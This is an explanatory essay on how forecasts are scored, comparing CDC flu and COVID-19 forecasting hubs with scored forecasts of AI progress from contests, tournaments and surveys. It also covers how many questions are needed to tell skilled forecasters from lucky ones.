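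A broad forecast can still be right several months ahead. In August 2025, CDC published an outlook for the coming respiratory disease season. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the overall peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. Errors about separate diseases can offset each other in a total, so a correct total is weak evidence that the experts understood its parts.

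### Flu forecasters still have the problem

More years of practice have not solved this problem. On 10 December 2025, FluSight's ensemble predicted a likely increase in national hospital admissions, but its range was too low. As in the COVID-19 waves, admissions rose much more steeply than expected.

CDC had warned in December that the forecasts might not reliably predict rapid changes. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026), it added that performance had declined in recent weeks as admissions rose, and advised readers to interpret the forecasts with greater caution. The ensemble's forecast for the week ending 24 January ranged from 18,100 to 64,300 admissions. In February, when the ensemble showed a likely fall, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) still carried a notice about lower accuracy during rapid changes that season.

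Overconfidence has also persisted. In its *season summary 2025*, the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University reported that most models' 95% prediction intervals for the 2024–25 flu season covered less than 95% of outcomes. The group took this to mean that the models' most extreme quantiles were too close together.

A top-ranked model can still be overconfident. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which adapts a method for filling in missing parts of images. Its developers report that it ranked 24th of 27 models on mean WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. (The Delphi group names another model as the best of 2024–25, probably because it compared a different set of forecasts.) But Influpaint's 90% intervals contained only 52.6% of outcomes in 2024–25, down from 71.7% the year before.

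Some of the error at turning points can probably be fixed. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, start from the fact that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. They multiply a model's forecasts by

exp(−θ × the sum of the forecast values)

where θ is a number estimated from the model's past errors. If θ is 0.0002, a model that forecasts 1,000 admissions in total has its numbers cut by 18%, and one that forecasts 4,000 has them cut by 55%. The correction therefore hardly affects small outbreaks and strongly restrains forecasts of endless growth.

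Gibson and colleagues applied the multiplier to the COVID-19 hub's ensemble forecasts for June 2021 to May 2023. It reduced error by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks. They did this retrospectively, knowing how the waves had ended, so a prospective test might show a smaller gain. Because the multiplier can't exceed 1, it can keep a forecast from overshooting a peak but can't correct one that is too low at the start of a wave. In their simulated epidemic, θ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, because the earlier data gave no sign of a peak.

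### The trouble with scoring only the surges

Since surges matter most, it seems natural to score forecasters only on surges. But that rewards people who always predict one.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, which is the most anyone could know. A second knows only the long-run average. The third, whom they call the extremist, also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. These are their average errors:

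| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Knows only the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but does best on the outcomes that make the news. Lerch and colleagues give the financial crisis of 2007–08 as an example. Afterwards, the public saw the economists who had predicted it as superior forecasters and gave little attention to their other predictions. People who judge AI forecasters by whether they foresaw the latest surprising breakthrough make the same mistake.

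Choosing which outcomes to score makes a proper score improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose the organisers multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, and the forecaster believes the outcome has probability density g(y). The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). If the weight is 1 for surges and 0 for everything else, the forecaster does best by claiming that a surge is certain.

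One solution is to ask forecasters for the probability of a surge every week, including the weeks without one. Suppose a surge happens in one week out of ten, and one forecaster gives it a 10% chance every week while another gives it 90%. In surge weeks alone, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better. Over all weeks, the scores are 0.09 and 0.73, and the first forecaster does better.

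Lerch and colleagues recommend a more general version that averages such Brier scores over many high thresholds. When all the thresholds were above the 95th percentile of outcomes, the scores in their simulation were 0.018 for the best forecaster, 0.019 for the one who knew only the average and 0.575 for the extremist. The extremist did clearly worst, but the other two were almost tied. Rare events provide little evidence whichever formula is used, and in further simulations, statistical tests based on such scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecaster than tests based on ordinary scores.

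Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, suggests grouping forecasts by predicted value instead of by outcome. An evaluator could take all the weeks in which a team predicted about 50,000 cases and check whether the actual count averaged about 50,000. Grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster look biased. Tichy's clearest example is grocery items that sold no units on a given day. Any sensible forecast for them was above zero, so every forecast in that group was too high even though the forecaster did nothing wrong.

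The results by phase are harder to interpret because Lopez and colleagues grouped weeks by what actually happened. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would tend to look too low in weeks when cases turned out to be rising and too high in weeks when they turned out to be falling, so some of the underprediction when cases were rising comes from the grouping.

The dilemma can't explain the whole failure, because the 50% intervals contained too few outcomes even over the entire period, with no selection of weeks. Reich and colleagues, who knew about the dilemma, also point out that coverage was poor for several weeks in a row in several separate waves. Chance can produce an occasional bad week, especially when all the states move together, but repeated runs of bad weeks are a sign of a real fault in the forecasts.

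### How the case forecasts were withdrawn

The hub's failures were visible early. CDC's own evaluation showed the low coverage of November 2020. Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues independently scored the public forecasts with a version of the log score. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* (February 2021), they reported that the models had missed the abrupt changes in cases in July and November 2020 and had forecast deaths more accurately than cases.

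On 6 September 2021 the hub's organisers cut the official case forecast from four weeks ahead to two, and on 27 September they cut it to one. They also limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days. Reich and colleagues admit that they had set no criteria beforehand. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast should not be published if its 95% intervals had ever contained less than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test.

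They considered widening the intervals based on past errors, but worried that the forecasts might become too vague to use. They also declined to restore the longer-range forecasts after a few good months, since those forecasts could look accurate for a long time and then fail for weeks. They wanted to see good forecasts through both the rise and fall of another wave before restoring them.

When Omicron arrived, even the one-week case forecasts failed. CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021. HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), a notice from CDC's parent department dated 26 January, said that recent case forecasts had shown "low reliability" and that CDC would keep collecting them but would not publish a summary until performance had improved for a sustained period. CDC formally discontinued the case forecasts in February 2022, according to its *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical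 Modeling* (2023).

Public scoring worked here, though slowly. It exposed the failure, let outsiders confirm it and gave the publisher a reason to withdraw a product that people were using. Ten months passed between the low coverage of November 2020 and the first cut, and the Delta wave began in the meantime. A rule written in advance might have forced an earlier decision. CDC withdrew the ensemble even though it still beat the baseline on average, because the agency considered the stated ranges too unreliable for people to plan around, a fault that an average score can hide.

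CDC's second reason for stopping was that testing habits were changing, so it was no longer clear what share of infections the case counts captured. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis of the phases without the weeks that had revised or anomalous counts, and the results hardly changed. That check can't account for infections that people found with a home test and never reported. By early 2022, even a perfect forecast of reported cases would have been a less reliable guide to the epidemic than it would have been a year earlier.

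## What scored AI forecasts have shown so far

The scored record of AI forecasting is much smaller than that of the disease hubs. A FluSight team can make more than 5,000 forecasts in one winter, while the largest set of scored AI questions described here has 152, and some contests had about ten or fewer. In most of these exercises, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. On other targets, such as computing power, revenue and public concern, they erred in both directions. Few organisers compared the forecasts with a simple rule that is hard to beat, so it is often unclear how much skill a good score represents.

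### A contest decided by one day

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the first results:

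| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast.

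Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but not the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. An AI system scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. A single result on a benchmark where scores rise in jumps is weak evidence that forecasters are generally too pessimistic. It is better evidence that these forecasters were overconfident, since their distributions left almost no room for a jump. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language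 benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, so there was some precedent.

Steinhardt also entered the second round, forecasting in July 2022 for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had a month's more information than Steinhardt. With only two questions, this ranking could easily be luck.

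In 2022, Steinhardt guessed that AI researchers would have done even worse than the professional forecasters. In 2023, the researchers who made formal forecasts seemed to be doing better. Steinhardt suspects that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, where nobody had a reason to think carefully about numbers.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on papers and chips

The results of a larger contest on Metaculus were more complicated. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had resolved by June 2023, using the site's combined forecast when each question closed.

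Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in different categories offset each other. Benchmark scores came out higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers came out lower. Economic indicators also came out slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

Of the 32 benchmark questions, 15 had outcomes in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, about twice as many as calibrated forecasts would produce. Of the 17 questions about numbers of papers, 15 had outcomes below the median forecast. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because many questions covered the same quantity over overlapping periods. For example, three were about papers on reinforcement learning.

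Many of the benchmark misses were small, but the forecast intervals were extremely narrow. For a test of recognising objects in photographs, the crowd gave a 50% interval of 57.3 to 57.6 for June 2021, and the result was 58.7. Forecasters had assumed that the current record would stand, but a new paper beat it about a month after the question closed. As with MATH, they would have done better to allow for the chance that a single paper would raise the record.

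The largest relative miss was instead an overestimate. The crowd expected the best graphics card in January 2022 to deliver 68.8 points of performance per dollar on a standard test, and the result was 23.2. Prieto blames a surge in prices after the pandemic, driven by supply disruptions and cryptocurrency mining. This counted as slow AI progress under the tournament's categories, but it is weak evidence of how well the forecasters understood AI. Prieto also doubts the relevance of questions about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

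Overall accuracy was poor. Prieto uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. Forecasts on AI questions averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. The AI questions may have been harder than the site's usual ones, or forecasters may have put less effort into them.

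Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the forecast horizon lengthened, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to +0.002 per day, or roughly ±0.7 per year, and the average score was 0.7. The data are therefore consistent both with no effect and with one extra year eliminating all of the forecasters' skill.

### Beating an ignorant baseline and a sensible one

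Metaculus defended its record in an analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved on the site by early 2023. It scored both the plain median of users' forecasts and a combination that gives more weight to users with better past scores and pushes probabilities further from 50%. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) |
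|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted combination | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts close to chance. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which the crowd's probabilities were perfectly calibrated by construction, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 can therefore be about the best achievable on these questions. The weighting improved forecasts on yes-or-no questions and slightly worsened them on numerical ones, much as weights based on past scores improved forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and worsened forecasts of cases.

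The baselines are much weaker than those of the disease hubs, however. They assign 50% to every yes-or-no question and equal probability to every value in the allowed range on numerical questions. Suppose a benchmark runs from 0 to 100%, the current record is 60% and the record a year later is 65%. The baseline scores 0.106, while a forecaster who repeats today's 60% scores 0.05, which is 53% better. The Metaculus median improved on the baseline by 44%. It may well have beaten a "no change" forecast too, but this comparison can't show that.

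The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with two tougher baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The tournament's 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and domain experts, made forecasts between June and October 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

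The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the past trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, so the tournament did measure some skill.

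That result covers all 38 questions, including those on carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly. AI benchmark scores changed fast, so the "no change" rule must have predicted them poorly. The trend rule could have done well or badly on those questions, depending on how much data it had and how the benchmark's gains slowed as scores approached 100%.

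On AI, the participants' forecasts were clearly poor. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

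Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts did slightly better than the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.84 against 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

The domain experts' lead on AI may not mean that they understood it better. People who work on a technology may simply be optimistic about it, and over these three years optimism made AI forecasts more accurate. Domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster forecast $4.50,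 and the actual figure was $7.50. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### The 2025 survey

The best set of benchmark forecasts so far comes from AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and most were early in AI-related careers. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030.

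The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column shows the size of each forecast's error divided by that of a "no change" rule, so a number below 1 means the forecast beat the rule.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
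| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 5.6 |

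The forecasters beat a forecast of "no change" on every benchmark and on revenue, but did far worse than it on public concern. Beating "no change" about a year ahead is a real success, but it is easy to do when everyone knows that AI is improving. A forecast that extends the past trend would be a fairer test. Many respondents said they forecast revenue this way, assuming it would grow two- or threefold a year.

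The companies' revenue came out at almost twice the forecast, even though the crowd that made it expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8-fold within a year.

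The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors offset each other in the overall median. Nothing offset the error on Cybench, where some respondents thought the tasks were hard and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

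Respondents could also add 80% intervals, and about a third did so on most questions. Across all seven questions, roughly 78% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. The share ranged from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. The overall figure is weak evidence of good calibration because the roughly 900 intervals cover only seven outcomes. With two more questions like revenue, the respondents would have looked overconfident.

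The survey also included yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings for its models. Three resolved, all as yes. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give useful help to people without expertise in biological weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

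The AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff placed in the top tenth of 413 ranked forecasters, though it lists only those who agreed to be named. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They gained most on the questions about Cybench and public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, and in each case they expected faster progress than occurred. These ranks reflect their survey answers, and the events in the project's scenario, *AI 2027*, need separate grading.

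### Results that arrive before the deadline

The 2026 round of the survey closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026 and covers the whole calendar year, so it can't be scored yet. Some other forecasts for 2026 already look wrong, most of them from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a design much like that of a disease hub. The panel has 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most numerical questions, participants give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the institute scores each one with the same kind of lopsided penalty used in the weighted interval score. But many of the questions ask about 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few outcomes are available.

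In a survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score forecast for the end of 2030, within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader noted that the section had only 15 problems, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

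The panel also forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

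The median expert's forecast seems to have added little to a simple rule that the horizon doubles every seven months, the rate in the earlier example of a change in METR's tasks. Under that rule, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, close to what the experts forecast. AI systems achieved most of that increase in under three weeks.

Early results like these overstate how often forecasters guess too low. Both questions asked for the best result by a deadline, and a record can only go up, so a forecast that is too low may be proved wrong within weeks, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. If an unbiased panel made 20 median forecasts for the year, and half would turn out too low and half too high, a report in July might list several underestimates but could not list any overestimates. The LiveCodeBench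 miss is large enough to be informative anyway, but a count of early misses is almost no evidence of the panel's bias.

The same caution applies to individuals who check their own forecasts early. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten qualitative predictions with five months of the year left. The blog's author had also made a forecast of METR's 50% time horizon in mid-January, which looked clearly too low by early March. A prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the author found the case more ambiguous after looking closer.

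### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed several independent checks, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers was more than 250,000 pages long.

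In 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. Anyone judging these forecasts by the news would say the panel badly underestimated AI.

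The question has not resolved, however. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute must declare the problem solved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For help from AI to count, five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably needed it.

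The Clay Institute called the proof historic but said that a computer check alone does not satisfy its rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Because of the two-year wait, the proof can't count before November 2028. To count by the end of 2030, it needs a qualifying publication by the end of 2028. Mayland notes that seven years passed between publication and the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem already settled.

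Mayland gave the 2027 question a 2% chance of resolving yes, having noticed that the two-year wait made a yes almost impossible. Under these rules, that forecast will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0004, which is close to perfect, even though AI proved the most famous of the problems more than a year before the deadline. The score is fair because Mayland forecast the question as written, but it measures how carefully a forecaster read the rules. A reader who took the 2% as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

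The 20% for 2030 is harder to judge. Some panelists may have doubted that AI could do the mathematics, while others may have expected the Clay Institute to be slow to recognise a proof. Mayland, who gave 40%, suggested that the question's detailed terms might explain the lower medians. The final resolution can't separate the two reasons, but separate questions about whether a correct proof would exist and when the institute would recognise it would have done so.

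Metaculus users answered related questions with different conditions, so forecasters with identical beliefs about AI could reasonably have given very different numbers. In November 2025 the crowd gave a 38% chance on isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof may not count for that question. In June 2026 its median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, though only 17 people had forecast.

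### Predictions without probabilities

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has one of the longest records of public predictions about AI. Each edition includes up to ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a strict hit rate of 48%, which excludes partial hits. The latest batch had the lowest strict hit rate, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

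This record can't show whether its authors are good forecasters because it doesn't include probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had an 80% chance. Someone who bet against every prediction would have been right 36 times out of 69 if partial hits counted as failures. The authors say that most of their predictions concerned unlikely events and that someone could score well by predicting nothing unusual. That is plausible, but no one can check it because they didn't write down the odds in advance. They also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each verdict.

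By their own account, the forecasters were wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2023 they predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this a miss, but it later came true. In an analysis of their predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and geopolitics.

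### Which way the errors point

These records differ in who made the forecasts, when, and what they forecast:

| Exercise | Questions scored | Horizon | Simple comparison | Errors on AI benchmarks | Errors on other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, first round | 4 | under a year | none reported | three too low, one too high | – |
| Metaculus tournament | 69 | 4 months to 2 years | even spread | mostly too low | papers and computing power too high |
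| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 38 | up to 3 years | "no change" and trend | too low | climate technology too high |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 10 | about a year | "no change", calculated above | two close, two too low, one too high | revenue too low, public concern too high |
| LEAP, early outcomes | 2 | under 14 months | none reported | too low or nearly overtaken | – |

Forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark progress across different platforms, years and kinds of forecaster, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the design of one contest. One likely cause is that people used the current record as their default forecast and left too little room for a single paper or model to beat it. Another is that developers work directly on benchmarks once they become well known, whereas nobody has a comparable way to lower graphics card prices or raise voters' concern.

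The Metaculus tournament results fit fairly well with the idea that AI improves on tests faster than forecasters expect but affects the real world more slowly than they expect. The revenue result contradicts this idea, because revenue is clearly a real-world measure and it was almost twice what the 2025 forecasters predicted.

It is also unclear whether forecasters have learned to expect faster progress. The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks than earlier crowds, but they were already unusually enthusiastic about AI. Near the end of the same year, forecasts from LEAP's broader panel of experts were again far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro. The two groups answered questions about different benchmarks, so either enthusiasm or easier questions could explain why the AI Digest respondents did better. Forecasters also can't fix the problem simply by predicting faster progress. On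 SWE-bench Verified in 2025, the crowd expected the previous year's rapid gains to continue, and its forecast was seven points too high.

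## Whether AI progress yields enough comparable outcomes to score

AI forecasting does not yet produce enough comparable outcomes to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. AI Digest's yearly survey yields about ten outcomes to score, most of which depend on the same general progress in AI, and the measures used to determine them keep changing. Disease hubs also have interdependent outcomes and changing measures, but they have many more weeks of data, and their organisers have found ways to score forecasts when the data change.

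### Why twenty questions may count as three

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to progress quickly in a given year and another expects it to progress slowly. If progress is fast, the first will probably score better on nearly every benchmark question. Twenty such questions would then provide little more evidence about who forecasts better than one would.

The formula that showed why thirty similar forecasters can be worth only two also works for questions. Take the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question. If these differences have a correlation of ρ between any two questions, their average over n questions is only as precise as an average over

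n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent questions. This table gives that effective number:

| Questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 between them provide about as much information as three independent questions, and another 80 add almost nothing. The effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

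It is unclear which column describes AI surveys. Epoch AI notes that AI models' results on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with their results on the survey's three other benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one general capability. Forecasters' score differences could be less correlated than these test results, though. Mixing subjects also lowers the overall correlation. Twenty questions in four unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, would count as about 6.7 independent questions.

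Recruiting more forecasters doesn't make up for having few outcomes to score, because they all forecast the same ones. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, but chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.39). The test also treated each respondent as a separate observation, even though they all forecast the same five benchmarks. Even a highly significant result would mostly have shown which group's expectations matched what happened in 2025.

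### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

The standard calculation for comparing two averages gives the number of independent questions needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the forecasters' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of their question-by-question score differences. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

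If d is a quarter, n is about 125. A quarter of a standard deviation may sound like a fine distinction, but it isn't. Suppose every question is a coin flip. One forecaster correctly says 50% each time, another is always too confident, and the organisers use the Brier score:

| What the overconfident forecaster always says | d | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | about 31 |
| 75% | 0.25 | about 125 |
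| 60% | 0.1 | about 785 |

So a ten-question survey would often fail to expose someone who claimed to be certain about coin flips. (The log score would expose that person at the first miss, but it would be little better than the Brier score at catching the one who says 60%.)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, reach similar numbers for a contest in which AI systems try to beat prediction-market prices. They calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 in Brier score with 80% power takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions, and that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. An advantage of 0.02 is again not small, since it is what a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would gain over prices that were always wrong by 14 percentage points. By early 2023, only 64 yes-or-no questions about AI had ever resolved on Metaculus.

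Collecting 125 independent questions at ten a year would take more than 12 years. If the survey asked 20 questions a year but they counted as only three independent ones, it would take about 42 years, assuming each year was independent of the others. Few people would still be taking part, and AI would have changed so much that their early scores might no longer be meaningful.

Large differences in skill show up much sooner than small ones, and some conclusions don't require ranking individuals. When an outcome falls far outside nearly everyone's range, as the 2022 MATH result did, one question is enough to show that the group was overconfident about that question. Showing that one forecaster is reliably better than another takes many more questions.

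### Flu forecasts are correlated too

The disease hubs also provide fewer independent outcomes than their size suggests. A FluSight season covers 53 places for about 30 weeks, which gives the figure of 1,590 outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the score differences between two teams have a correlation of 0.3 across places in the same week. The 53 places then count as about three independent places, and the whole season counts as about 96 independent outcomes if each week is independent of the last. Flu weeks plainly aren't independent, so the real number would be lower. Under these assumptions, a full season has fewer than the 125 independent outcomes needed to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

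Lopez and colleagues found evidence of such correlation in the COVID-19 case forecasts. They calculated Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 if neighbouring places are no more alike than distant ones and near 1 if neighbours are very alike. For the ensemble's relative WIS in each state it was 0.36, far more clustering than chance would produce. (Moran's I isn't the ρ in the formula, so it can't simply be substituted.)

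Dividing the country more finely adds little information. About 97% of the 9.7 million forecasts that Lopez and colleagues evaluated were for counties. Even if the correlation between counties were only 0.05, the 3,143 counties would count as about 20 independent places in a given week, compared with about 15 for the 53 places in FluSight. An AI hub that split one benchmark into dozens of sub-scores would gain little information for the same reason.

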